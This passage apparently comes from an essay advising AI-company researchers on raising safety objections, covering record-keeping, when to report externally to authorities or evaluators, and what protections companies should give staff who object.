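A dated forecast protects both sides from hindsight bias. If the predicted incident never happens, the researcher also learns something about their own judgement. The record should stay on the company's systems, because taking confidential files home can turn a safety dispute into a disciplinary one. For the same reason, researchers should not discuss work in disappearing messages.

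Reporting outside the company is justified when the danger is serious and the internal channels have failed, would take too long or lead back to the person responsible. It is best to see a lawyer first, then tell an authority that can act and give it only the detail it needs. An evaluator is a good choice if the company has agreed in writing that staff may speak to it freely. When METR interviewed Anthropic's staff for one of its reviews, for example, those employees had an approved way to speak to an outsider. Publishing should come last and should leave out the dangerous details.

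A company that wants staff to obey orders they think are wrong has to make it worthwhile for them to object internally. It should state in writing whom they may talk to and about what, let them raise objections with someone other than their manager, and answer serious objections with reasons. It should not threaten their pay or shares if they criticize it after leaving, as OpenAI's exit agreements did until 2024. When it dismisses someone who has raised a safety concern, someone outside that employee's chain of command should review the evidence.

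Without these protections, staff have less reason to trust the company's decisions or keep their objections internal. They can refuse the work, go to a regulator or leave. Before accepting a job, a researcher can ask when an objection from junior staff last delayed a release, and whether the person who raised it still works there.
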